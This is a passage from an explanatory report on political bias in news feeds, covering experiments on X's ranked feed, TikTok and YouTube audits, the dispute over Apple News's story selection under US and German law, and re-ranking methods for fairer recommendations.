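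*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run between July and September 2023. The researchers randomly assigned American users to either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks. The experiment was completed by 4,965 people. Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts each feed would have shown them. A language model then sorted about 270,000 posts from each feed by type of account and political lean.

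| Type of account | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets, total | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Liberal news outlets | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Conservative news outlets | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Political activists, total | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| Conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Compared with the chronological feed, ranking cut liberal news outlets' share of the feed by 56% and conservative outlets' share by 59%. It under-served professional news on both sides by similar amounts, and showed more from activists and entertainers instead.

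The chronological feed is a generous baseline for news outlets because it gives more space to accounts that post often, though a publisher could still reasonably complain about these figures. Suppose someone follows five outlets that each post 40 times a day and 95 people who each post five times. The outlets are 5% of the accounts but supply 30% of the posts. If ranking cut their share to 11%, they would still have more than twice the space they would get if it were divided equally among accounts.

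Ranking also favoured posts that were already popular. The median post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the ranked one. The "For You" feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so it introduces people to unfamiliar sources. But a source that is new to one reader may already be well known to others, and a small local outlet whose posts get a dozen likes would benefit little.

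### Milder outlets and unmoved opinions of X

The news that remained after ranking came from more moderate outlets. Wang and colleagues used ratings from the company Ad Fontes Media, which run from −42 for the most liberal outlets to +42 for the most conservative. The size of the rating, ignoring its sign, measures how extreme an outlet is, and the average size was 1.2 points lower in the ranked timeline.

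They also multiplied each outlet's rating by the user's politics on a scale from −3 to +3, so higher scores mean more agreeable news. The New York Times, rated about −8, scores +24 for an extremely liberal user and −8 for a slightly conservative one. The average score was 2.8 points lower in the ranked timeline. The paper also describes the ranked news as slightly more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant.

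These results cover only tweets that link to rated outlets, which were under 2% of the total. They leave out angry political posts and activists' commentary without such links. A ranked feed could therefore contain milder news outlets and more partisan politics at the same time, which is roughly what the two experiments together found.

The audit also tested whether people noticed the changes. Participants' estimates of the slant in their own timelines fairly closely matched that of the outlets they had seen. But seeing more slanted news didn't change their opinion of whether X favoured liberals or conservatives. Those who saw more reliable news even considered it slightly less credible.

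Satisfaction with X fell from 3.38 out of 5 in the first, unrestricted week to 3.23 with the chronological timeline and 3.21 with the ranked one. People seem to have disliked losing the choice between timelines more than they disliked either one. About two-thirds of the tweets they saw in the first week came from outside the timelines, such as from profile pages, so comparing timelines misses much of what people see on X.

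### More conservative posts, even for Democrats

Gauthier and colleagues found that ranking increased the share of conservative posts much more than that of liberal ones. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked feed, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. After adjusting for differences between participants, they estimated that conservative posts were 19.9% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts 3.1% more likely.

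Whether this makes X unfair to liberals depends on what the ranked feed is compared with. Relative to the chronological feed, ranking clearly helped conservatives more than liberals. But liberal posts were still almost twice as common as conservative ones in the ranked feed, so a conservative who expected an even split could also call it unfair. Neither comparison is obviously right for these users, 46% of whom were Democrats, 21% Republicans and most of the rest independents.

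With ranking, the conservative share of the political posts in Democrats' feeds rose from 5.4% to 9.3%, so ranking did not simply hide the other side. News links showed a similar pattern in the first week of Wang and colleagues' audit, before the researchers restricted anyone's timeline.

| Readers | Opposing content | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats (Gauthier and colleagues) | Conservative share of political posts | 5.4% | 9.3% |
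| Left-leaning users (Wang and colleagues) | Right-leaning sites' share of news links | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Republicans and independents (Gauthier and colleagues) | Liberal share of political posts | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| Right-leaning users (Wang and colleagues) | Left-leaning sites' share of news links | 13.5% | 11.8% |

In both studies, people on the left saw more from the other side when X ranked their feeds, while people on the right saw slightly less. Only the result for people on the right fits the usual account of the filter bubble. The increase for people on the left was large in proportion but amounted to few posts. If half of the first 100 posts in a Democrat's feed were political, about three would be conservative in the chronological feed and about five in the ranked one.

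One likely reason is that Democrats follow so few conservatives that almost any selection of strangers' posts would add some conservative ones. But that doesn't easily explain why the conservative share also rose for Republicans and independents, who already saw plenty of conservative posts. Those posts may also have attracted more engagement in 2023, from opponents as well as supporters.

A larger conservative share also does not mean that Democrats got a fair picture of conservative opinion. As the tests of tone on Twitter showed, ranking can pick out the most hostile posts from the other side. Gauthier and colleagues found that ranking favoured each group's own side more strongly among activists' posts, the opposite of the overall pattern.

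### Why switching ranking off changed so little

Before the experiment, 76% of Gauthier and colleagues' participants used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. This let the researchers test the effects of both starting and stopping the use of ranking. The table shows, in percentage points, how people assigned to switch feeds differed from people assigned to keep the same one.

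| Outcome after seven weeks | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. When the researchers combined all the questions about policies and current events, switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, about enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. Switching ranking on did not affect which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

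About 3,760 people took part in the comparison that found no effect from switching off the personalised feed, while about 1,200 took part in the other. The estimate from the larger comparison is precise enough to rule out an equal shift in the liberal direction, so a shortage of data does not explain the lack of an effect.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts, five of them conservative. With ranking on, the feed also shows popular posts by strangers, and over seven weeks the person starts following three conservative activists. If the person then returns to the chronological feed, the strangers' posts disappear, but the three activists' posts still appear. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years has probably already followed such accounts, and will still see their posts after switching ranking off.

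Data on whom participants followed support this explanation. People who switched ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal accounts or news outlets. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Switching ranking off had no comparable effect on whom people followed.

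This would also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes on Facebook, since their experiment only switched off ranking. Experiments in which people stop using Facebook remove the followed accounts as well as the ranking. One, in 2018, reduced polarisation. Another, during the 2020 election, may have reduced votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

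However, the evidence about followed accounts is weaker than the evidence about attitudes, because the researchers had lists of those accounts for only about 560 of the people who started on the chronological feed. A difference of 3.7 percentage points in that group amounts to roughly ten people. The experiment also doesn't show that following the activists caused the change in attitudes, because people saw the ranked posts at the same time.

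People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to ranking. In this sample they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't measure traits such as a desire for control.

Most of the shift in attitudes appears to have come from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, even though the conservative share of political posts in their feeds grew the most. The researchers caution that the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Still, the pattern suggests that giving an unpopular view more space doesn't necessarily persuade the people who dislike it.

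### How far the 2023 results reach

X has since introduced a newer ranking system and changed how it treats replies, so the percentages from 2023 may not describe the current feed, though they are still evidence of what engagement ranking can do.

The direction of the tilt might also depend on the time and place. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the software promotes whatever gets engagement, which in this case happened to be conservative content. This fits the results, because the average post in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological feed. But the experiment can't rule out a deliberate preference for conservative posts, since it did not compare liberal and conservative posts with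 equal predicted engagement.

The figures on feed content come from the small part of the sample that ran the browser extension on desktop computers, 784 participants at the start and 599 at the end. The averages are therefore less certain than they might seem from the hundreds of thousands of posts. The figure of 60% more conservative posts is especially uncertain because it depends on the subset who started on the chronological feed.

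A comparison with the chronological feed also can't show how much of the tilt comes from adding strangers' posts and how much from reordering the rest. A designer who wanted to remove the tilt would need to know this.

The other problem is that ranking also changes people's chronological feeds if, as the researchers suggest, it leads them to follow conservative accounts. Three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed, so it may already have influenced the chronological feeds used as their baseline. The comparison would then underestimate how much ranking has shifted what they see.

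### X after the 2024 election

A newer test found a stronger tilt on X. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 artificial accounts from 5 November 2024, the day of the American presidential election, to 28 November. They wrote descriptions of 14 characters with different ages, backgrounds and politics, and used the language model GPT-4o to play each one, liking posts, following their authors, reading replies or moving on. Each account browsed both feeds every day.

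The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. For example, right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feed, so an increase of 23.3% brings them to about 18.4% of the ranked feed.

| Posts | Share of chronological feed | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning accounts | Change, right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
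| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| By authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4% | −11.0% | +38.4% |

All the changes are statistically significant except the first two for left-leaning posts and the overall change for authors with many followers. As in 2023, left-leaning accounts saw more from the other side and right-leaning accounts saw less. Right-leaning posts increased about equally in both groups, so personalisation is unlikely to explain that increase. The fall in left-leaning posts for right-leaning accounts looks more like the filtering that Levy found on Facebook.

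Some accounts in each group behaved the same way but displayed a different age, gender or location. On average, this made little difference to the political content X showed them, although the effects varied between characters.

When Morosini and colleagues set up the accounts for this test, GPT-4o chose whom to follow from X's page of suggestions. The resulting chronological feeds contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones. That imbalance could reflect X's suggestions, GPT-4o's choices or the news of Trump's victory, and comparing the chronological and ranked feeds can't reveal it because it was there before ranking. The test also used only accounts that were new to X.

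### TikTok and YouTube

On TikTok, Republicans' feeds also favoured their own side more than Democrats' feeds favoured theirs. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 323 successful runs with scripted accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the method. In each run, an account spent a day watching up to 400 videos from one party's side, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Three language models labelled the videos from their transcripts.

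*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* found that accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic ones. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did, but most of it attacked Democrats instead of praising Republicans. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw. An audit that counted only how much content came from the opposing side would have rated the Democratic feeds as more balanced.

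Ibrahim and colleagues had no chronological feed as a baseline. They expected TikTok to treat Republican and Democratic accounts symmetrically, but applying the same rule to both can produce unequal feeds if one side supplies more videos. Suppose a recommender fills 70% of each account's political recommendations with videos from its own side and picks the other 30% at random from a pool that is 60% Republican and 40% Democratic. Videos from their own side would then make up 88% of political recommendations for Republican accounts and 82% for Democratic accounts.

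It isn't clear whether supply was unequal in this way. The researchers identified 75 Republican-aligned channels and 56 Democratic-aligned ones, but the leading Republican channels had published fewer videos. More of the Republican videos used for training came from independent creators, while more of the Democratic ones came from politicians. In all 48 of the team's models, the gap was larger than likes, comments, shares and follower counts predicted. Popularity is therefore an unlikely explanation, though TikTok may also use signals that outsiders can't see, such as how long people watch.

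Only 23% of the recommended videos had transcripts. The researchers compared the labelled videos with a sample of the others and found a similar partisan mix, but they could still have missed political messages in pictures or music. A survey of 1,008 TikTok users fits the results, as Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favoured their side. Such impressions are weak evidence on their own, as the hostile media effect suggests.

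YouTube seems to have leaned the other way. In a 2023 study, the same team found that the site's political recommendations in the United States skewed left. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested YouTube and found no general pull towards far-right videos. Engagement ranking therefore doesn't always favour the right, and results from one platform are a poor guide to another's political lean.

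## Is Apple News biased against conservative outlets, and would that be unlawful?

A conservative group counted the leading morning stories on Apple News over 12 months and found that about 1% came from right-leaning outlets. This is good evidence that Apple's editors give these outlets very little space, but it is almost no evidence of what appears in readers' personalised feeds. Even if the imbalance is deliberate, American law probably protects it unless Apple has misled people about how it chooses stories.

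### From a morning count to a federal warning

Apple News comes installed on iPhones and carries stories from more than 3,000 publications. In late 2025 the Media Research Center (MRC), an advocacy group that campaigns against what it considers liberal bias in the media, began publishing counts of how many of the app's top 20 stories each morning came from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, as rated by AllSides. Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources* reports that the MRC counted 620 stories in January 2026, of which 440 came from left-leaning outlets and none from right-leaning ones.

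On 11 February Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, wrote to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, warning that favouring stories for ideological reasons might break the law. 9to5Mac's *FTC chair questions Tim Cook over claims Apple News sidelines conservative publications* reports that the letter cited an MRC study and a New York Post article about a later MRC count. Both sources therefore relied on MRC data, and the Post was one of the outlets missing from the January count.

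Two days after the letter, a right-leaning outlet appeared in the top 20 for the first time in 100 days, according to *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026), published on NewsBusters, the MRC's own site. The table shows the MRC's counts. Only the January total includes some items from sources without a rating.

| Period | Stories | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
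|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 620 | 440 | 0 |
| February 2026 | 530 | 400 | 8 |
| March 2026 | 592 | 434 | 5 |
| Twelve months | 6,849 | 4,832 | 81 |

The one-year figures come from *60 to 1* (Moon, 2026), published on 17 November. The MRC's president, David Bozell, had already asked the FTC in March to investigate Apple. *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News* (Cornelio, 2026) reports that he asked again in a four-page letter on 30 November.

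Apple has said little in public. In a statement to the press about the January count, it said that its publications include Fox News, the New York Post and the Washington Examiner, and that users can follow or block outlets. Tani (2026), in *Apple News’ political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure*, reports that Apple did not publicly reply to Ferguson in the days after the letter.

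### Who chose the stories?

Apple's editors choose the Top Stories at the top of the app, and everyone in the same country sees the same ones. Any bias in Top Stories therefore comes from the editors or the rules Apple gives them, not from a recommender that has learned a reader's tastes. Other sections, such as For You, depend on what a reader follows and reads.

Critics of the count often object that Apple News is personalised. AppleInsider's *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2 December 2026) argues that the MRC doesn't understand how the service works and that its research methods create the problem it complains about. Tani also objects that the app looks different to each user and that users can choose to follow conservative outlets.

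This is a good objection to any claim about what all Apple News readers see. Someone who follows the Daily Wire may get its stories every day in For You, and the MRC's count would miss them. But it doesn't explain the lack of right-leaning outlets in Top Stories, because following an outlet doesn't change that section. Blocking one doesn't either, as Apple discloses on a support page.

Some of the MRC's 20 daily stories may have come from below Top Stories, further down the app, where the account the MRC used could have affected the results. AllSides collected only about six Top Stories a day in its own audit.

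The AllSides audit avoids this problem. In *Apple News Bias Analysis, 2025*, Weinzierl and Mastrine (2025) recorded the Top Stories and Trending Stories sections, neither of which was personalised, at 10 a.m. each day from 6 to 19 October 2025.

| Outlets' rating | Top Stories (82 articles) | Trending Stories (84 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Left or lean left | 54% | 46% |
| Centre | 35% | 12% |
| Right or lean right | 0% | 5% |
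| Not rated | 11% | 37% |

If right-leaning outlets had a 5% chance of filling each place in Top Stories, the chance of finding none among 82 articles would be only about 1.5%. If they had a 1% chance, finding none would be unsurprising. The audit therefore supports the MRC's conclusion that Apple's editors rarely pick these outlets, but two weeks of data are too little to show whether they ever do.

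The audit also found four right-leaning stories in Trending in two weeks. At that rate, the MRC should have found about 28 in 99 days if its top 20 had included Trending, but it found none. Either the MRC did not count Trending or Apple's selection had changed.

### Editors compared with an algorithm

An older audit, *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019), shows how much difference the editors made by comparing their Top Stories with Trending Stories, which an algorithm chose at the time.

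They began by checking whether Trending was personalised. They paid people across the United States to take screenshots of it at the same time, then compared them with the list on a simulated iPhone that had no user history. Of 83 usable screenshots, 74 showed only headlines that were also on the simulated phone. The other nine each had one extra headline that had been on the simulated phone's previous list, so the cause was a delay in updating. Moving another simulated phone through all 50 state capitals did not change the headlines.

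Since everyone got the same lists, one simulated phone was enough for the main test. It collected 1,268 Top Stories and 3,144 Trending Stories over 62 days from March to May 2019.

| Measure | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | 87 | 83 |
| Share of the most common source | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Share of the top three sources | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Share of the top ten sources | 55.7% | 74.8% |

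The editors spread their choices more evenly across outlets and picked more stories about policy and foreign affairs, while the algorithm picked more celebrity and sensational stories. But Diakopoulos wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review (2019) that Fox News, the country's best-known conservative outlet, was among the leading sources in the algorithm's Trending section and appeared far less often in the editors' Top Stories.

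The audit did not measure political lean, so it can't show whether the editors avoided Fox News because of its politics. They may have wanted fewer of the celebrity and crime stories that did well in Trending.

Replacing editors with an algorithm might therefore help a famous conservative outlet and hurt small ones. Local and regional outlets supplied 8.3% of Top Stories and no Trending stories. The Los Angeles Times accounted for about half of that 8.3%. Even the editors could overlook a local paper for technical reasons. When a federal judge in Oregon blocked a rule on abortion referrals, Apple News featured a report by The Hill, a national outlet. The Oregonian had published the story first, but not in the format Apple required.

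### Could the labels explain the result?

The MRC labelled outlets rather than individual articles, so the stories it counted as right-leaning in February included Fox News reports on colon cancer and a delayed NASA launch. Those reports would do little to satisfy someone looking for conservative opinions.

Some of the labels are also debatable. AllSides rates the Wall Street Journal's news pages as centrist, and the MRC counted the paper that way. Tani thinks this is a mistake because the Journal's opinion pages, which Apple News features heavily, clearly lean right. The Associated Press counts as left-leaning, though many readers would call it neutral.

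Changing these labels narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Apple News featured 54 stories each from the Journal and the Associated Press in January. If all the Journal stories counted as right-leaning and all the Associated Press stories as centrist, there would be 386 left-leaning stories to 54 right-leaning ones, or about seven to one.

The January count has other flaws. It included 27 of Apple's own items, mostly links to its daily podcast, and 30 stories from The Athletic, a sports site owned by the New York Times. Without these, the left-leaning share would rise from 71% to between 73% and 78%, depending on how the MRC classified The Athletic. The MRC also moved its daily check from about 10 a.m. to 8:30 a.m. during the month.

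NewsBusters' *Apple News Was Most Radical of Big Four News Apps in March* (2026) also shows signs of carelessness, giving two different figures for Google News's left-leaning stories, 382 and 318. The MRC counts a story again if it stays in the top 20 the next morning, so its totals overstate the number of separate choices. None of these problems would reduce a substantial number of right-leaning stories to a count of zero.

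### Which outlets could Apple have chosen?

Several right-leaning outlets take part in Apple News, so non-participation doesn't explain their absence from the 620 stories. Besides the three outlets in Apple's statement, Tani lists the National Review and the Daily Wire. If such outlets had supplied just 1% of the suitable stories in January, and editors had picked without regard to source, the probability of finding none among the 620 would have been about 0.2%. This figure is too low because some stories were repeated, but chance is still a poor explanation.

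Editors might have had reasons other than politics, such as preferring original reporting or considering some outlets unreliable. Apple says its editors vet stories for quality and accuracy. To test these explanations, researchers would need a list of the stories the editors considered, including those they rejected. They could then compare stories of similar quality about the same event from outlets with different leanings.

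Apple also influences what its editors can choose from. NewsBusters' *'Deceptive Trade'?* (2026) reports that Apple turned down the MRC's own publications because it no longer accepted unsolicited applications, although Apple's website encouraged publishers to apply. In Britain, the Daily Mail complained to regulators that Apple had "arbitrarily" kept it out since 2022. Tani reports that Apple then reversed the decision.

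On 19 February, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Apple asking for some of the missing information (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). She asked how much of the selection was done by people and how much by algorithms, whether Apple had audited it for political bias, and how an excluded publisher could appeal. She also requested internal data on the political distribution of featured stories.

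### How much space would be fair?

Without data on the pool, the MRC used readership as a baseline. For NewsBusters' *92 to 16* (2026), it took the 50 most-visited news sites in the United States in April and removed aggregators and unrated sites. Of the remaining 39 outlets, 25 leaned left, eight were centrist and six leaned right. By the MRC's count, the 50 sources that Apple News, Google News, MSN and Yahoo News together promoted most included 23 of the 25 left-leaning outlets but only one of the six right-leaning ones, Fox News.

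The test combined four apps, so it can't show what Apple alone did. But the mix of popular outlets can also serve as a rough baseline for the one-year counts.

| | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 39 popular outlets | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| Google News stories, one year | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Apple News stories, one year | 71% | 28% | 1% |

By this standard, Apple News's share of right-leaning stories is 14 percentage points too low, while its share of left-leaning ones is only 7 points too high. The "60 to 1" ratio in Moon's headline is therefore so high largely because there were so few right-leaning stories, rather than because there were unusually many left-leaning ones. The ratio also leaves out centrist stories, which made up more than a quarter of the total.

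The baseline is crude because it counts a site with ten million visits the same as one with a hundred million. Aggregators also send readers to the outlets they promote, so an outlet's popularity partly reflects the aggregators' earlier choices. Apple has no obvious duty to match the public's reading habits, since popular outlets can be unreliable.

AllSides' *Apple News Continues to Show Left-Wing Bias* (2026) reports that most of the aggregators it has audited took less than 10% of their articles from right-leaning outlets. RealClearPolitics was an exception, with 32% from the left and 35% from the right. Apple News is therefore an extreme case of a common pattern. The pattern may still be unfair, but because other aggregators share it, there is less need to explain it by a special policy at Apple.

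Right-leaning outlets get less space in Apple's edited selection than any of these baselines would give them. This supports the claim that Apple under-serves them, but not the claim that it suppresses them because of their politics. The best evidence of a deliberate policy is probably the timing, since eight right-leaning stories appeared in the 16 days after 99 days without any. But this could equally mean that editors had given little thought to the balance until a regulator complained.

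### Could a biased selection deceive customers?

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It doesn't require news services to be politically balanced, so Ferguson had to connect the choice of stories to the treatment of customers. The FTC says that favouring or suppressing stories by viewpoint may be illegal if it contradicts the company's terms of service, if it is so far from what customers reasonably expect that failing to disclose it misleads them, or if it causes them substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

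Apple's terms offer little support for a case. Ferguson's letter cited no provision that Apple might have broken, according to Ars Technica's *Trump FTC wants Apple News to promote more Fox News* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Federal Trade Commission Should Not Be the Ideological Speech Police* adds that the terms never mention political neutrality and that the letter did not announce a formal investigation.

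The argument about customers' expectations is stronger, but the FTC would have to show that reasonable users expected a politically neutral selection and that learning otherwise would affect their choices, such as whether to use the app. A survey might help establish this. Apple's public statements could matter too. Bandy and Diakopoulos note that Cook had said the human selection was not intended to be political.

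If Apple advertised that its editors ignored an outlet's politics but had an internal rule that they avoid Fox News, the advertisement would be a false statement of fact, and the FTC could try to prove that with documents and testimony. A promise of "the best stories" would be much harder to disprove. Counting the outlets featured can't establish deception in either case, because it doesn't show why the editors made their choices.

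Harm would also be hard to prove. Apple News is free, and anyone who dislikes it can open another app or go to the Fox News site. Readers can't avoid an imbalance they don't know about, but the FTC would still have to identify a substantial injury.

Bozell's request in March also included two narrower, less political complaints. He argued that Apple misled readers about whether they could block outlets and misled publishers about whether they could apply. A regulator could check both claims without deciding what balanced news looks like. Apple's support page weakens the complaint about blocking, because it discloses that blocking doesn't work in sections chosen by Apple's editors. The complaint about applications seems stronger if Apple was inviting applications while rejecting all unsolicited ones.

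### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment to the American constitution limits the government's power to control speech, including decisions about what to publish. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, cites this ruling in MediaPost's *FTC Chair Warns Apple Over News Curation*. She thinks action against Apple over how it selects news "would likely be unconstitutional".

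The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to social platforms in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas and Florida had passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The court sent both cases back without a final ruling on either law, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that selecting and arranging other people's speech can be protected expression, and that a state can't interfere merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

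The majority left open how far this protection extends to feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. That question doesn't arise for Apple's Top Stories, because people choose them much as newspaper editors choose a front page. Top Stories therefore has the clearest constitutional protection, although it is also the section with the clearest evidence of imbalance. A purely personalised feed might have less protection, but the counts provide no evidence about Apple's personalised feed.

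Ferguson accepts that the FTC can't act as the "speech police" or make Apple favour an ideology, but he argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect companies that mislead their customers. Even FIRE, a free-speech organisation that opposes FTC control of platforms' moderation decisions, agrees that false or misleading commercial speech has no protection. It objects that moderation decisions are editorial judgements, and that punishing them is different from punishing a false advertisement.

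Much would therefore depend on what the FTC asked Apple to do. An order to stop making a false claim about neutrality would leave Apple free to run the same stories, provided it described its selection honestly. An order to feature more conservative outlets would look much more like the Florida newspaper law. In his letter, Ferguson urged Apple to check that its selection matched its terms and to take "corrective action swiftly" if it didn't. Apple could have complied by changing either its terms or its selection.

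Ruane argues that the letter itself may have been unconstitutional if it was meant to pressure Apple into publishing certain material. Such pressure can work even if the company never loses in court. Apple News earns very little by Apple's standards, and the Daily Mail's experience in Britain suggests that Apple will change its practices when regulators take an interest.

### Germany's rule against discrimination

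German law gives publishers a more direct basis for complaint. The State Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, covers search engines, social platforms and other intermediaries that average more than a million users a month in Germany. They must publish the main criteria they use to select and rank content. Those with a particularly strong influence on how visible journalistic content is also must not discriminate against it.

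An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria without an objective reason, whether that helps or harms a publisher. It also discriminates if the criteria themselves systematically and unfairly obstruct a publisher. Normally only an affected publisher can complain, though regulators can act on their own in obvious cases.

Under the FTC's theory, the way a publisher is treated matters only if it means customers were misled. The German rule protects the publisher even if no reader notices. Intermediaries must also disclose their criteria, so a regulator can compare their behaviour with a stated standard, which Ferguson's letter lacked. But the rule does not require political balance or equal space for every outlet.

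The treaty might not cover a selection like Apple's Top Stories either. Its definition of an intermediary excludes services that combine other publishers' material into a single product of their own, and an edited selection could count as such a product. A personalised list of links to many publishers would fit the definition better.

The best-known case under the rule was about health information. In 2020 Google agreed with Germany's health ministry to show material from the ministry's website in prominent boxes when people searched for diseases. Commercial health publishers objected that this pushed their articles out of sight. In February 2021 a Munich court stopped the arrangement under competition law, and later that year the media regulator for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein found that it had broken the treaty's rule against discrimination. Google had openly favoured one named source,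 so the regulator did not have to infer discrimination from a count of outlets. A conservative newspaper that suspected a recommender of ranking it low would find discrimination much harder to prove.

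## Can a feed be made fairer without driving readers away?

Giving more space to unfamiliar outlets and unpopular views usually reduces the number of clicks the recommender predicts. In the few tests with real readers, modest changes made little difference to their satisfaction. But most of these tests were small or lasted only days or weeks, so they are weak evidence of how many people would eventually stop using a fairer service.

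### Re-ranking a finished list

Re-ranking is the easiest remedy to add to an existing feed. The recommender scores the shortlist as usual, and a separate program then rearranges it to meet a target while losing as few predicted clicks as possible. The target might be to give view B 40% of the exposure because it makes up 40% of the pool.

Suppose a feed has five places, and the five highest-scoring stories all support view A. Readers who look at these stories have a 10%, 9%, 8%, 7% and 6% chance of clicking on them, respectively. For the two highest-scoring stories supporting view B, the chances are 5% and 4%. Every reader looks at the first place, and the chance of looking at the others falls with rank according to the same logarithmic weights as in the earlier five-story example.

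| Order of the feed | View B's exposure share | Expected clicks per 100 feeds |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, A | 0% | 25.0 |
| A, A, A, B, B | 27.7% | 23.4 |
| A, B, B, A, A | 38.4% | 22.1 |

Replacing the last two stories reduces clicks by about 7%. Moving the new stories up to second and third place brings view B close to its target but raises the total loss to about 12%. The move loses roughly twice as many clicks per percentage point of exposure gained as the replacement does, so a designer might reasonably stop short of the target.

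These estimated losses are only as reliable as the click predictions. For an outlet that the recommender has rarely shown, the predictions could be far too high or far too low. The program also needs data on which view each story supports, and it can't restore stories that the rough filter removed before scoring.

### Hiding the publisher or the politics

Designers can also train the recommender to ignore who published an article. In the Microsoft News experiment, this roughly tripled the relative chance that an article from a less-clicked publisher would reach the top ten, with little loss of accuracy. But readers still see the publisher's name, and some will skip articles from publishers they don't know.

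A similar method, described by Earl and colleagues, removes political lean. One network turns an article into a list of numbers, and two others use it to produce two shorter lists. A classifier then predicts from each short list whether the article is left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Training rewards the software when the classifier succeeds with one list and fails with the other. The two short lists together must also reproduce the original list, which discourages the software from discarding information. The recommender uses only the short list from which the classifier can't detect political lean.

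This should stop a recommender from favouring articles for their partisan wording, but it can't balance a topic that one side's outlets cover more than the other's. Earl and colleagues therefore keep the political list and use it to find articles with a different slant.

### Recommending what opponents like

Their method first averages the political lists of the articles a reader has clicked on. It compares this average with those of nine typical readers, one for each of Pew's political types, and uses the pattern of distances to find the eight people whose politics differ most from the reader's. It then recommends articles that these eight people, and others similar to them, have liked.

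Earl and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated readers, each with a history of 20 articles, and compared it with ordinary collaborative filtering. The table shows the percentage of recommended articles that readers would click on.

| Simulated readers | Articles liked by similar readers | Articles liked by opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Solid liberals | 74% | 40% |
| Core conservatives | 77% | 37% |
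| Devout and diverse | 42% | 33% |
| All readers | 64% | 41% |

The recommendations became more varied, rising from 0.50 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 means equal numbers of articles at all five political ratings. The readers' own preferences averaged 0.92, so even the more varied feed was narrower than they would have accepted.

The overall click rate fell by more than a third. Earl and colleagues wanted this drop because it meant the method was finding articles outside people's habits, but a publisher would be less pleased with it. The simulation also can't show how people would react over time, such as whether they would get annoyed and delete the app.

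The recommendations depend heavily on how the software identifies opponents. When the researchers chose opponents by ordinary click patterns instead of political lists, all 107 technology articles recommended to core conservatives came from outlets with the most liberal rating, −2 on a scale from −2 to +2. With the political lists, the average rating was milder, at about −0.9. A crude attempt at balance could therefore show readers only the most extreme outlets on the other side.

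### Five weeks with a Swiss news app

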